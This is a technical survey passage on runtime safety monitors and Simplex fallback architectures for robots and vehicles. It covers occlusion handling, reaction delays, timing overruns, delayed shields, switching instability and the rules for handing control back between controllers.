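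*OcclusionCBF* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) extends backup barrier functions to obstacles the robot cannot see. The method assumes that an obstacle could be anywhere in the hidden regions and could move in any direction, up to a known top speed. The monitor encloses each hidden region in a polygon. For each moment of the fallback's rollout, it expands the polygon by the distance an obstacle could have travelled by then, plus a fixed radius that covers the sizes of the robot and the obstacle, errors in perception and in the robot's own position, and any extra clearance. The rollout must stay outside all the expanded regions and end in a terminal set.

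The terminal set is harder to find here than for the car and the wall. The region where an obstacle might be keeps growing, so a robot that stops may later be inside it. At the edge of the terminal set, the fallback has to retreat at least as fast as the region expands.

Kim and colleagues prove that the robot avoids obstacles that move in ways the prediction covers, provided that it starts in a recoverable state and its state is still recoverable each time new observations redraw the hidden regions. The theorem assumes this second condition but doesn't ensure it. In a crowd, a moving obstacle can create a new blind region close to the robot, and the proof doesn't guarantee that the fallback will still work.

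OcclusionCBF was tested in simulation on two robots, one with limited turning and one with limited acceleration. Each robot ran in 100 random layouts per level of crowding, in a 30 m square with moving obstacles. Both had a top speed of 1 m/s, the same as the assumed top speed of hidden obstacles. Among the methods that strictly enforced all their constraints, OcclusionCBF had the highest success rate at every level of crowding. In the most crowded layouts, it succeeded in 86% of runs for the robot with limited turning and 70% for the one with limited acceleration. Its other runs ended in a collision or left the robot with no permitted command. Each update took 1.6 to 4.5 ms on average, compared with 7 to 187 ms for planners that predict hidden obstacles and under 1 ms for a filter that ignores them.

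Failures occurred in 14% and 30% of runs despite a proof of collision avoidance, perhaps partly because the benchmark did not fully meet the theorem's conditions. For the robot with limited acceleration, the terminal condition required a clearance of 0.5 m at the end of the rollout, whatever the robot's direction of travel. The robot needs that distance to stop from 1 m/s, but stopping takes a second, during which a hidden obstacle could advance another metre. A robot heading towards the hidden region could thus satisfy the terminal condition and still be unable to keep clear. Violations could also occur between the sampled moments at which the monitor checked the rollout.

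Loosening the terminal condition raised the same robot's success rate in the denser layouts but removed the guarantee. The simulations gave every controller the position and velocity of each visible obstacle, so they did not test the method with poor measurements.

In a physical test, a small wheeled robot approached a crossing where a wall hid a second robot. With a filter that considered only visible obstacles, the first robot reacted too late and the two collided. With OcclusionCBF, it steered away from the hidden area before the second robot appeared, then reached its goal. The test demonstrates the mechanism in one scene but does not measure how often it works.

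The top speed assumed for other road users involves the same tradeoff as the margin for sensor error. If designers set it at 5 m/s and a cyclist rides at 8 m/s, the guarantee doesn't cover that cyclist. If they set it at 15 m/s, the car must drive very slowly past every parked lorry.

### What a monitor's specification should report

Engineers who set the margin and design the fallback need to know which sensors the monitor depends on and what it assumes about places those sensors cannot cover. Suppose two monitors each miss one danger in 1,000, and either can trigger a takeover. If their misses are independent, both miss only one danger in a million. If a tenth of each monitor's misses come from a shared cause such as fog, the combined rate is at least one in 10,000. The false alarms add up in either case. Collins Aerospace instead uses two sources to keep a position estimate available.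 Its system normally uses GPS velocity to estimate the distance from the runway's centre line, and switches to a camera-based estimate when GPS is unavailable or less accurate. The camera also resets the GPS position, so a camera error can pass into the GPS-based estimate. A specification should list such links.

A monitor's miss rate should be reported with the number and type of dangerous cases used to measure it. To show with 95% confidence that a monitor misses fewer than one danger in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 representative dangerous cases without a miss. Such cases are rare in ordinary operation, so most must come from simulation or staged tests. The less these resemble real dangers, the less reliable the measured rate is.

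False alarms are easier to measure than missed dangers because they occur during safe operation. The rate per hour of safe running is more useful than the rate per check. At ten checks per second, a false alarm in one of every 10,000 checks means 3.6 needless takeovers per hour.

The last item is the maximum latency, which typical values cannot replace. Kaczmarek's *Verifiable Control and Calibrated Trust in Embodied Neuromorphic Agents for Safety-Critical Applications* describes a safety supervisor for a lunar rover that runs its monitor and override logic in 0.35 ms at the median and 0.48 ms at the 99th percentile. The rover's control cycle lasts 2 ms, so about five cycles in every second take longer than 0.48 ms, and the percentile doesn't limit how much longer. Those figures also cover only the logic. The specification should state the longest time from when a danger becomes measurable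 to when the monitor orders a takeover, including sensor and estimator time.

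## Delay between danger and takeover

The reaction delay is the time between the state becoming dangerous and the fallback's command acting on the plant. The plant keeps moving during this time. The monitor's latency is one part of the delay. The table splits a half-second delay into parts, with durations chosen for illustration.

| Part | What happens | Duration | Distance at 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
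| Sampling | The danger arises just after one check and waits for the next | 0.10 s | 2 m |
| Sensing | Sensors take readings and software turns them into an estimate | 0.10 s | 2 m |
| Computing | The monitor predicts what comes next and decides | 0.05 s | 1 m |
| Handover | The fallback starts and its command replaces the complex controller's | 0.05 s | 1 m |
| Actuator response | The brakes build up to full force | 0.20 s | 4 m |

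Braking from 20 m/s at 6 m/s² takes 33.3 m, so with a half-second delay the car needs 43.3 m. The earlier monitor, which had no delay, rejected a command 34 m from the wall and stopped the car 0.7 m short of it. With the delay, the brakes would begin to act at 24 m, and the car would hit the wall at 10.6 m/s.

A car that holds its speed v during a delay ρ and then brakes at rate b needs a distance of vρ + v²/(2b) to stop. The delay accounts for a larger share of this distance at low speed. With a delay of 0.5 s and braking at about 6 m/s², a car moving at 5 m/s covers 2.5 m during the delay and only 2.1 m while braking, so a faster monitor would help more than better brakes.

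### The worst command during the delay

The figure of 43.3 m assumes that the complex controller holds a steady speed until the fallback takes over. If the car instead accelerates at 2 m/s² for the half second, it covers 10.25 m and reaches 21 m/s. It then needs another 36.75 m to stop, for a total of 47.0 m. A monitor that allowed only 43.3 m would let this car hit the wall at 6.6 m/s.

The safety argument holds for any complex controller because it makes no assumptions about that controller's commands. Designers therefore cannot dismiss acceleration during the delay as an unlikely coincidence. A margin based on steady speed relies on the complex controller behaving well during the delay, when the monitor has just judged its course to be dangerous. The monitor must instead check that the plant can recover from every state it could reach during the delay, under any command the complex controller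 can give.

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formal rules for safe distances between vehicles, makes the same assumption. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (Dehler, Thakur and Buchholz, 2026) describes the safe distance as depending on the response time, the maximum acceleration during that time and the minimum braking rate afterwards. For a stationary obstacle and the numbers above, the rule gives 47.0 m.

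Designers can reduce the margin by limiting what the complex controller can command. If a trusted limiter caps acceleration at 0.5 m/s² near the wall, the car needs 44.2 m. The limiter must be outside the complex controller, or a fault in that controller could remove the limit. The worst command depends on the plant and the danger. For a car passing a cyclist, it may be a turn of the steering wheel.

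### When the computation runs late

Safety margins must allow for the longest possible delay, but computing time is hard to bound. In *Space Processor Computation Time Analysis for Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance*, Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues (2024) timed barrier-function filters for a small spacecraft that inspects another. Tested on its own on a radiation-tolerant processor, a filter with a predefined safe set typically took 0.12 ms and at most 0.42 ms. A filter that simulated a fallback typically took about 5.5 ms and at most 9.2 ms. A third, which needed a nonlinear solver, had a comparable median of 8.4 ms in one configuration, but its slowest run hit the 60-second cut-off.

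Dunlap and colleagues estimate that the spacecraft needs no more than ten decisions per second, and they conclude that every filter except the solver-based one can keep up on all the processors they tested. But their results show that on a commercial board, the filter with the predefined safe set typically took about 4 ms and in one run took 148 ms, longer than the 100 ms available for each decision.

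The longest observed run is not a proven limit either. In *Building Safe Autonomous Systems Using Imperfect Components*, Xu, Ganguli and colleagues explain that caches, pipelines and layered memory make execution times on modern hardware vary widely, and rare runs are far slower than the rest. A guaranteed upper bound is hard to find, and a cautious one leaves the processor idle most of the time. They propose specifying which patterns of missed deadlines are tolerable, such as no more than m misses in a row, and calculating how far the plant can stray under them. If the car's monitor runs every 0.1 s and never misses more than two deadlines in a row, the misses add at most 0.2 s to the reaction delay, or 4 m at a steady 20 m/s.

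The outcome also depends on which command the plant receives after a missed deadline. Xu and colleagues describe two common policies, repeating the last command and sending zero. In a Simplex system, the last command may have come from the complex controller, in which case repeating it prolongs the danger. If the command is zero, the car coasts and a quadcopter falls.

*Safety Enforcement for the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (de Niza, Andersson and Moreno) describes a small verified program, called a temporal enforcer, that handles missed deadlines. Each task gets a time budget with a short reserve at the end. If the task has not finished when only the reserve is left, the operating system suspends it, and the enforcer uses the reserve to issue a safe command. The suspension also keeps an overrunning task from delaying lower-priority ones.

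De Niza and colleagues tested this on a small drone that had to stay inside a virtual fence. The safety check on the drone's position used a general-purpose logic solver, and despite several attempts to speed it up, they never obtained a guaranteed time limit for it. When the check took too long, the enforcer issued the safe command, which was to hover, and the drone stayed inside the fence.

A suspended task may finish later and produce a command based on old sensor readings. Letting that command through could undo the hover. De Niza and colleagues leave designers to decide whether to allow it, because the decision depends on the application.

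### A fallback that is already running

Handover takes longer if the fallback has to start first. Dehler and colleagues measured this for a car that can send its trajectory planning to a nearby server over a mobile network. Using the server saves onboard computing power but slows the response. The fallback is the car's own planner, which is normally inactive while the server is planning.

Across 500 simulated runs, the 99th percentile of the response time was 0.319 s with the local planner and 0.450 s with the server. Switching back to an inactive local planner took 95.76 ms on average. The switch took 53.69 ms on average when the planner was already running at a reduced rate (warm standby) and had its settings for the emergency response. Each average covers 30 switches.

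The car decides when to warm up the planner by testing two response times against the RSS distances:

- If the situation is safe at 0.450 s, the server keeps planning.
- If it is dangerous at 0.450 s but safe at 0.373 s, the time for the local planner plus a warm switch, the server continues and the local planner goes into warm standby.
- If it is dangerous at 0.373 s, the local planner takes over and carries out the emergency response.

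For the car heading towards the wall at 20 m/s, with the same acceleration and braking limits as before, these response times correspond to distances of 45.6 m and 43.5 m. Starting the backup controller from inactive would need 44.6 m, so warm standby saves about 1.2 m. However, the car crosses the 2.1 m between the two thresholds in a tenth of a second, which leaves little time to warm up the backup.

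In simulation the car spent an average of 15.5 time steps in this intermediate state before the situation became dangerous. It had less warning in eight test drives with a real car, where the situation passed through the intermediate state to dangerous six times and jumped straight to dangerous four times, so the preparation could not help in four of the ten switches. In seven other cases the danger receded and the car avoided an unnecessary switch. These drives used longer response times, partly to make critical situations easier to create, so the proportions may differ in ordinary use.

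The timing figures are also too weak for a guarantee. Dehler and colleagues argue that a 99th percentile is sufficient because, at about ten cycles per second, latency exceeds it only once every ten seconds, and the next cycle is very likely to be on time. At 20 m/s, the car travels another 2 m while waiting for that next cycle. But they note that heavy traffic raises latencies, which can slow many cycles in a row. The switching times are averages, so some switches will have taken longer than the value used in the calculation.

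### Turning a safety certificate into remaining time

Many complex controllers recompute their control law while the plant runs, and a new law may take a while to compute and verify. If the current law is certified safe for another 19 ms and a replacement takes 20 ms, a scheduler that checks only whether the certificate is valid now will start the replacement too late. Malik (2026), in *Compiling Spatial Certificates into Temporal Contracts for Latency-Aware Control*, converts the certificate into a number of seconds, which the scheduler can compare directly with the delays.

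The certificate is a function h of the state, and the current law is safe as long as h stays at or above a threshold h_min. Engineers prove offline that h never falls faster than some rate α(h). The remaining time is then at least

Φ = ∫ ds/α(s), taken from h_min to the present value of h.

The integral adds up the time h needs to fall through each small step at its fastest permitted rate. Φ therefore drops by at most one second per second, as long as the conditions of the proof hold.

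In Malik's example, one car follows another. The certificate h is the gap between them minus 5.55 m, and the closing speed may not exceed √(16 + 16h) m/s. This gives a lower bound on the remaining time, Φ = (√(16 + 16h) − 4)/8. The remaining time is at least 1 second when h is 8 m and at least 2 seconds when h is 24 m. The car evaluates this formula at each sample and needs no simulation, unlike the monitors that compute reachable sets as the plant runs.

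The scheduler samples Φ at intervals of Δt. Computing, verifying and installing a new law takes at most L, the regeneration latency. The scheduler requests a new law when Φ falls to L + 2Δt or below. With L = 50 ms and Δt = 20 ms, the threshold is 90 ms. If Φ is 91 ms at one sample, it is at least 71 ms at the next, when the scheduler requests a new law. The new law arrives within 50 ms, while the old one still has at least 21 ms left. One Δt covers the delay before the scheduler detects the crossing, and the other keeps the old law valid until the sample after the new law arrives.

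Malik proves this in general. If regeneration starts when Φ is greater than L + Δt, then more than Δt remains whenever it finishes. If the new law fails verification or comes late, the old law stays in control until a sample shows Φ at or below Δt, when the fallback takes over. Some time is still left then, because Φ was above Δt one sample earlier. Malik also proves that the system stays safe forever, under assumptions that include two about the fallback.

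The first assumption is that switching to the fallback is instantaneous. Φ may be almost zero at the switch, so a handover that takes any time can run past the end of the certificate. With a handover of 54 ms, like the warm switch of Dehler and colleagues, the old law could be uncertified for nearly all of it. Designers could fix this by adding the handover time s to both thresholds. The fallback would take over at Δt + s (74 ms here), and the request for a new law would go out at L + 2Δt + s (144 ms). They would then have to show that the fallback works from every state the plant could be in when the handover ends.

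The second assumption is that every state in which the fallback might take over, meaning every state with Φ between zero and Δt, lies in the fallback's safe domain. Malik leaves this for engineers to verify offline. Having time remaining does not guarantee it. Suppose the certificate for the car and the wall were the distance to the wall, and the car's top speed were 20 m/s. At 30 m, Φ would be 1.5 seconds, but full braking from 20 m/s could no longer prevent the crash.

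The example allows for some of the delay that the theorem leaves out. The 5.55 m includes a 2.05 m buffer for a reaction time of 0.18 s and braking from a closing speed of 4 m/s. But this assumes the closing speed stays at 4 m/s during the reaction time. If it rose at 8 m/s², the worst relative acceleration in Malik's model, the buffer would have to be 3.3 m.

In simulations with regeneration latencies of 10 to 100 ms, Malik's scheme kept the cars apart, while two simpler schedulers that reacted only when the gap reached a fixed distance did not. A scheduler that simulated the plant at every sample was equally safe, but each check took 121 microseconds on a small processor, compared with 2 for Malik's formula. The tables record no use of the fallback under Malik's scheme, and in four of the six settings the scheme never requested a new law. The tests therefore provide no evidence on either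 assumption about the fallback.

### Shields that act on old observations

Sensing delay means that the monitor works from an out-of-date state. Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation*, add this delay to the safety games that Alshiekh and colleagues used for shields. Their shield receives the state from up to δ steps ago and the δ actions that the agent has chosen since. It computes every state those actions could have led to, whatever the environment did in the meantime, and allows a new action only if it is safe in all of them.

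The shield stores the commands it has approved since the last observation, so it can work out the car's own movement without assuming worst-case commands. Only the movements of other road users are uncertain. A monitor that leaves the complex controller in charge during a slow handover lacks this advantage, because it has not checked the commands that reach the plant in that time.

A direct solution would need a separate game state for every possible queue of δ actions, and the number of queues grows exponentially with δ. Cano Córdoba and colleagues instead use an earlier algorithm that increases the delay one step at a time. If the agent cannot stay safe from a state with a delay of one step, it cannot with two, so the algorithm deletes that state before increasing the delay.

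When the shield rejects an action, it often has several safe replacements. Cano Córdoba and colleagues tried two ways to choose among them. One selects for states that would remain safe under the longest delay, and the other for states that are the most steps away from any unsafe state. Because the present state is uncertain, the shield compares averages over all the possible ones. The two methods usually chose the same action, and the second needed less computation.

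Tests of the shields used CARLA, a driving simulator, with a deliberately reckless driver. In one scenario, two cars approached a crossing without signals, and the shield controlled only one of them. The game used to compute the shield had half-second steps and over a million states, and it overestimated acceleration and underestimated braking. With delays of up to three steps, or 1.5 s, the shield prevented a collision in every case tested. Longer delays made the car brake earlier. They also made the shield switch on and off several times in one approach, because it prepared for manoeuvres by the other car that often did not happen.

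In the other scenario, a pedestrian near a crossing could move up to 1 m per step, so each step of delay added a metre of uncertainty about their position. The car again braked earlier as the delay grew. It sometimes entered states in which the shield permitted no action, which Cano Córdoba and colleagues attribute to rounding in the model, but it never broke the safety rule. Computing the shield took 0.8 seconds without delay and 119 seconds with a three-step delay.

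The loss of performance is clearer in a simple grid world, where a robot collected treasure while avoiding a child who chased it. With a delay of three steps instead of none, the robot's average score fell from 42.5 to 26.8, and the shield's interventions rose from 91 to 122 per 2,000 steps. The child's moves were random, but each figure is an average over 100 games.

The guarantee covers delays up to the δ that the designers chose. If an observation arrives later than that, the shield's set of possible states may not include the true one.

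### A deadline for the recovery

A fallback that takes over in time may still bring the plant back too slowly. Adhikary and Dey design fallback controllers that must return the plant from anywhere in a region to its normal operating range within a set time. That time is measured from the takeover, so it doesn't include the reaction delay.

One design method turns the deadline into a minimum rate at which a Lyapunov function V must fall. Suppose the edge of the safe region is twice as far from the target state as the edge of the normal range. V grows with the square of the distance, so it must fall to a quarter of its value by the deadline. With a deadline of 1 second and a controller that acts every 20 ms, V must fall by 2.7% at each step. With 2.5 seconds, 1.1% is enough. The software then searches for a controller that achieves this rate and has the largest possible forward-invariant region.

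Shorter deadlines left fewer usable controllers. For an inverted pendulum, the method produced eight controllers for a deadline of 2.5 seconds, some of which had to act only about every 200 ms. For a 2-second deadline it produced three, all of which had to act at least every 60 ms. The controllers for a 1-second deadline had regions too small to be usable. Controlling an aircraft's pitch was easier, and five controllers met the 1-second deadline.

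The proof of the deadline has a gap because it assumes that the squared distance falls by the same factor as V, which is true only if V weights all directions equally. If V = x² + 100y², a plant that starts at y = 1 has V = 100, and when V has dropped to 25 the plant could be at x = 5, farther from the origin than where it started. The simulated trajectories did recover in time, but the simulations used linear models of both systems.

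### A human as the fallback

Some vehicles hand control to a person, who needs time to notice the alert, look at the road, work out what is wrong and move their hands and feet. *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined the results of 129 studies. The average takeover time was about 2.7 seconds, but the averages of individual experiments ranged from under one second to almost 20. Drivers holding a phone or another device took longer.

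The average driver takes 2.7 seconds to take over. At 20 m/s, the car travels 54 m in that time and needs about 88 m in all to stop. Many drivers take longer, so a margin of 88 m would be too small for them. If the driver takes 10 seconds, the car needs 233 m.

Under UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems, the system keeps driving after it asks the driver to take over. It must wait at least 10 seconds before it starts a manoeuvre to bring the car to a minimal risk condition, unless the car or the system has a severe fault. The system must also respond to an imminent collision itself. The driver is therefore the fallback only for events that the system can foresee well in advance, such as the end of a motorway, and if the driver does not take over, the system carries out the minimal risk manoeuvre.

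The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) reported much shorter handovers in June 2022. In 16 crashes where Teslas using Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, hit emergency or road-maintenance vehicles, Autopilot gave up control on average less than one second before impact. An average driver would not have reacted in that time, and even a driver who braked fully one second before impact, with no reaction time, would slow from 20 m/s to only 12.6 m/s before hitting the obstacle.

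Autopilot requires the driver to watch the road throughout and to act without waiting for an alert, so the finding does not mean that it caused the crashes by switching off. Where video was available, NHTSA found that the scene ahead would have been visible for an average of 8 seconds before impact. At 20 m/s, a car travels 160 m in that time, which is enough for an attentive driver to stop. An inattentive driver had only the last second to react, and a record of who was in control at impact would show the driver.

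## Instability caused by switching, and the return from the fallback

A system that runs for hours may switch controllers many times, and the pattern of switches can make it unstable even if every takeover is on time. Two controllers that can each bring a plant to rest on its own can drive it away from rest when they alternate.

### Two stable controllers that diverge together

Suppose a plant has two state variables, x and y, and both should be zero. Controllers A and B make them change at these rates:

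| Controller | Rate of change of x | Rate of change of y |
|---|---|---|
| A | −0.1x − y | 2x − 0.1y |
| B | −0.1x − 2y | x − 0.1y |

In an example with numbers from *Stability via multiple Lyapunov functions*, the state circles the target once every 4.4 seconds under either controller alone and gets 36% closer each time. Its path is a shrinking ellipse, stretched by a factor of √2 along y under controller A and along x under controller B.

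Now suppose A runs while x and y have the same sign, and B runs while their signs differ. From x = 1, y = 0, A carries the state a quarter turn to y = 1.27, because the stretch multiplies the distance from the target by 1.41 and the damping multiplies it by only 0.89. B then stretches the path the other way and carries the state to x = −1.60. After one full turn the state is 2.6 times as far from the target as at the start, and after five turns (22 seconds) it is over 100 times as far. If A and B swap roles, still with four switches per turn, the state gets 84% closer each turn, which is faster than with either controller alone.

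Branicky published the standard example of this kind in 1998, and *Instability in the Simplest Class of Continuous Switched Linear Systems* follows it in its construction. Testing fixed mixtures of the controllers doesn't reveal the problem either, because every weighted average of A and B is stable. *Stability with respect to periodic switching laws does not imply global stability* (2025) notes that two-variable systems with this property can still diverge under periodic switching.

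### A common Lyapunov function or a dwell time

One way to prevent this instability is to find a common Lyapunov function, a single V that falls whichever controller is running, so that no order of switching can make it grow. For linear controllers, engineers look for one matrix P that satisfies the matrix inequality for both controllers. Lin and Antsaklis (2009), in *Hybrid Dynamical Systems*, show that such a P always exists if the controllers' matrices give the same product in either order. They also report that a linear system is stable under every switching pattern only if some common Lyapunov function exists, although it need not have the form xᵀPx. A and B therefore have no common Lyapunov function of any form.

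The other cure is a dwell time, the minimum time a controller must stay in charge before another switch is allowed. Suppose that under each controller the distance from the target after t seconds is at most Me^(−βt) times the initial distance. M allows for an initial stretch, and β is the rate of decay. A controller that stays in charge for τ seconds then multiplies the distance by at most Me^(−βτ), which is below 1 if

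τ > ln(M)/β.

For A and B, M is √2 and β is 0.1 per second, so the dwell time must exceed 3.5 seconds. The bound is nearly exact here, because switching every 3.3 seconds, after three quarters of a turn, still makes the distance grow by about 1% per switch.

An average dwell time is less strict. It limits the number of switches in t seconds to N₀ + t/τₐ, so a few switches may come close together. With N₀ = 3 and τₐ = 10 seconds, a system may switch at most nine times in a minute.

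Both remedies assume that every controller is stable, but nobody has shown that the complex controller in a Simplex system is. Lin and Antsaklis warn that staying too long with an unstable controller, or switching to it too often, can cause instability. The safety induction still applies, because it covers any sequence of switches. If its six assumptions hold, the plant may oscillate inside the recoverable set but cannot leave it.

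### Chattering and sudden changes of command

Rapid switching, which engineers call chattering, can also occur at the monitor's boundary. Suppose the safety rule is a speed limit of 20 m/s. The complex controller always proposes accelerating at 2 m/s², the fallback brakes at 6 m/s², and the monitor decides every 0.1 s. At 19.9 m/s the monitor rejects the proposal, because the car would reach 20.1 m/s. The fallback slows the car to 19.3 m/s, the monitor approves acceleration again, and three steps later the car is back at 19.9 m/s. The car never breaks the limit, but control switches between the two controllers five times a second, and the acceleration jumps by 8 m/s² each time.

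A stricter condition for returning control reduces the switching rate. If the complex controller regains control only at 18 m/s or less, the fallback brakes for 0.4 s and the complex controller accelerates for 1.2 s in each cycle, and the rate falls to 1.25 switches a second.

Even a single handover can produce a jump. In *Dynamic Simplex*, Luo, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2023) point out that the complex controller may be driving faster than the fallback can handle, so their takeover starts by reducing the speed. They also run the incoming controller briefly in the background before it takes charge, so that it catches up with the plant's current state. This warm-up matters most for controllers with memory, such as a cruise control that adds up past speed errors. When the incoming controller is the fallback, the warm-up adds to the reaction delay.

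### Giving control back

Early Simplex designs avoided repeated switching by not returning control to the complex controller automatically. According to *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019), a complex controller that proposed an unrecoverable command stayed disabled until somebody re-enabled it. That suits a faulty software upgrade but is a poor fit for a neural network that makes an occasional mistake. In some plants, the fallback also cannot stay in control indefinitely. An artificial pancreas gives insulin to people with type 1 diabetes. The fallback in Phan and colleagues' design switches the pump off to prevent dangerously low blood sugar, but the patient cannot go without insulin for long.

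The architecture returns control to the neural controller under one of two rules. For the pancreas, the monitor simulates the neural controller for the next ten steps and returns control if no step would trigger another takeover. If the neural controller then departs from the simulation, the usual check still triggers a takeover when needed, so a bad prediction causes extra switching but no safety violation.

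A small rover that has a top speed of 0.8 m/s and brakes at 1.6 m/s² switches controllers based on distance. The fallback takes over if the next step would leave less room than the braking distance plus 0.21 m, or 0.41 m at top speed. The neural controller gets control back only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 m away. The rover needs five steps at top speed to cover the extra 0.4 m, and the fallback takes over one step early, so at least four steps must pass before the next takeover.

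A fallback that only braked would leave the rover too close to the obstacle to meet this condition. The fallback therefore stops the rover, turns it to a randomly chosen safe heading and drives it until there is enough room.

### Retraining while the fallback is in charge

While the fallback is in control, the neural controller keeps proposing commands that the plant does not carry out. A model predicts the state each command would have led to, and the training data include the proposed command, the predicted state and a reward. For the rover, a command that would trigger a takeover gets a reward of −20,000. The fallback's commands are left out of the data, so the network does not learn to copy them.

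Phan and colleagues compared the two kinds of training data on an inverted pendulum. Networks trained on the fallback's corrections proposed an unrecoverable command in all 1,000 test runs, while networks trained with the penalty never did.

The rover started from 10,000 random positions in a field of 12 obstacles. The fallback took over in 456 runs and drove for about 71,000 steps in all, each of which produced one retraining update. Phan and colleagues then tested the network without any fallback:

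| Result in 1,000 runs | Initial training | After 71,000 retraining updates | After 3 million more updates of ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the target | 865 | 970 | 879 |
| Proposed an unrecoverable command | 100 | 8 | 78 |
| Ran out of time | 35 | 22 | 43 |

Retraining worked better than ordinary training because it concentrated on states near the switching boundary, where the network made its mistakes. The obstacles stayed in the same places, so the table doesn't show how the retrained network would perform with a different layout. The retrained network still failed in eight runs, so it needs the fallback.

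For the pancreas, Phan and colleagues deliberately stopped the network's initial training early. The fallback took over in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the remaining 9,600. Tested alone, the original network output an unrecoverable command in all 1,000 runs, and the retrained network did so in none. The paper reports only 61 retraining updates, which is hard to reconcile with the 250 takeovers, since each should have produced at least one. The patient was a linear model with no random variation, and the monitor and the retraining both used that model for their predictions, whereas a real patient's response would differ from it.

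### Dynamic Simplex: planning the return

The return rules of Phan and colleagues depend on whether the neural controller would soon trigger another takeover. Luo and colleagues also consider whether returning is worthwhile. They treat the choice of controller as a sequential decision problem, in which each choice affects later ones. The state includes the car's speed, the road, the weather, the traffic, any sensor failures and the number of switches so far. The monitor decides again whenever one of these changes, such as when rain starts or a camera fails.

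Each choice earns a score for expected speed minus a score for the likelihood of a collision. The two directions use this score differently:

- **Takeover:** a neural network, trained on 164 hours of simulated driving, estimates the scores of both controllers. The fallback takes over if its score is higher.
- **Return:** a planner simulates possible futures over the next three stretches of road and chooses the option with the best total score. A penalty that grows with the number of switches discourages going back and forth. The car also may not return control at junctions, on roundabouts or during lane changes.

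The planner took 0.94 seconds on average. That would be too slow for a takeover, but the fallback is already driving while the planner works. The penalty doesn't apply to takeovers because it could delay a necessary one.

Luo and colleagues drove each of four tracks 30 times in the CARLA simulator. They compared their method with a one-way Simplex system and with a two-way system that used the immediate score in both directions. The table shows median travel times and the average number of returns per run.

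| Track | One-way | Two-way, immediate score | Dynamic Simplex | Returns, immediate score | Returns, Dynamic Simplex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City centre | 251 s | 129 s | 152 s | 4.5 | 2.4 |
| Suburb | Never finished | 108 s | 111 s | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| Motorway | 565 s | 427 s | 362 s | 4.7 | 3.0 |
| Tunnel and city | 146 s | 117 s | 106 s | 2.4 | 1.5 |

The one-way system never finished the suburban track because its fallback, the simulator's autopilot, kept control once it took over and could not complete that track even on its own. When Luo and colleagues blocked the centre camera at a random moment in each run, the two-way system with the immediate score failed to finish 33 of 120 runs, and Dynamic Simplex failed to finish six.

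These results cover performance and observed collisions but provide no guarantee. In the experiments, both the network used for the takeover decision and the fallback are unverified. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their data-driven method is not verifiable, and they expect real applications to add a proven condition for the takeover.

### A return that waits for the plant to settle

*Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) uses a dwell time instead. The delivery robot in the paper must stay within 1 m of a planned path along a pavement. The complex controller is a neural network that may drive at up to 1 m/s. The fallback steers towards a point 1 m ahead on the path and drives at no more than 0.5 m/s.

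As in any Simplex design, the monitor must switch to the fallback while the fallback can still bring the robot back to the path without breaking the rule. The system can switch back only after the fallback has had time to settle the robot on the path.

Jäger and colleagues estimated the fallback's maximum deviation and settling time from about 1.2 million simulations with different starting states and random paths. Within the region they accepted, the robot strayed at most 0.681 m from the path and settled within 12.45 seconds, which they used as the dwell time.

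In tests on a square track, a deliberately undertrained network strayed 2.75 m from the path when it drove alone and 0.936 m under the Simplex design. The robot stayed within the 1 m limit by 6 cm, but it exceeded the predicted maximum by a quarter of a metre. Jäger and colleagues attribute the excess to the track's sharp corners, which were not among the simulated paths. A slightly harder corner might have pushed the robot past the limit.

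The dwell time also slowed the robot on the square track. With a fully trained network, the Simplex robot averaged 0.492 m/s there, against 0.730 m/s for the network alone and 0.490 m/s for the fallback alone. The fallback covers about 6 m in the 12.45-second dwell time, and the sides of the track were 7.5 m and 10 m long, so a takeover at a corner left the fallback in control for most of the next side. On a gently curved track, the Simplex robot was as fast as the network.

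### When a dwell time blocks an urgent action

Dwell times also appear in systems with several AI agents. *Taming the Agentic RAN* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) studied two simple rule-based programs, standing in for AI agents, that control a simulated mobile base station with 51 blocks of radio capacity. The first gives more blocks to a group of users who need low latency (short delays). The second saves energy by cutting the total number of blocks when it detects spare capacity. Each cut raises latency again, so the first agent asks for more blocks.

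Natanzi and Tang put an arbiter called AURA between the agents and the network. AURA only accepts or rejects proposed changes and has no fallback controller, so it is not a Simplex monitor. A change must keep the allocations within the total, be at least one block in size, and not touch a variable that changed in the last 8 seconds.

The 8 seconds follow from the loop delay, the time before an agent can see the effect of its last action. An agent that acts again too early adds a second correction while the first is still taking effect, and so overshoots. Natanzi and Tang estimate the loop delay at about 7 seconds. They measured only the 0.27 seconds needed to apply a change, then added the agents' 5-second cycle and about a second for collecting data.

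With the arbiter, the average swing in the total capacity fell from 8.4 blocks to 0.4. The second group of users missed its throughput target 0.3% of the time instead of 40%. The low-latency users missed their target more often, 93% of the time instead of 85%, although they missed it 83% of the time even with no agents. The dwell time probably contributed little, because it accounted for only 11 of the arbiter's 548 rejections. The other 537 were for proposals that would have exceeded the total.

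The dwell check applies to every proposal, however urgent. AURA ranks proposals that restore latency above the others, but uses the ranking only to settle conflicts. Suppose demand jumps and the low-latency users need ten more blocks. Their agent adds two at a time and acts every 5 seconds, so the dwell check would reject every other proposal. The fifth increase would arrive 40 seconds after the first instead of 20.

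For a car, the same rule could be fatal, because the monitor could not take control back for 8 seconds after returning it. A dwell time that applies in both directions has to be longer than the loop delay to prevent oscillation, but short enough for the monitor to take over in time. It cannot be both when the danger develops faster than the loop delay.

The Simplex designs limit chattering without delaying takeovers by restricting only the return. In the design of Jäger and colleagues, control can return no sooner than 12.45 seconds after a takeover, but the fallback can take over again at any moment after the return. Their robot can therefore complete at most one round trip between controllers every 12.45 seconds. Luo and colleagues penalise only returns, and Phan and colleagues add the extra distance only to the return rule.

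The exemption is easier to grant to a fallback than to AURA's agents. Ordering full braking twice has the same effect as ordering it once, so a repeated takeover cannot overshoot the way repeated requests for two more blocks can. An urgent request to AURA could have the same property if it asked for a fixed emergency allocation instead of an increase.

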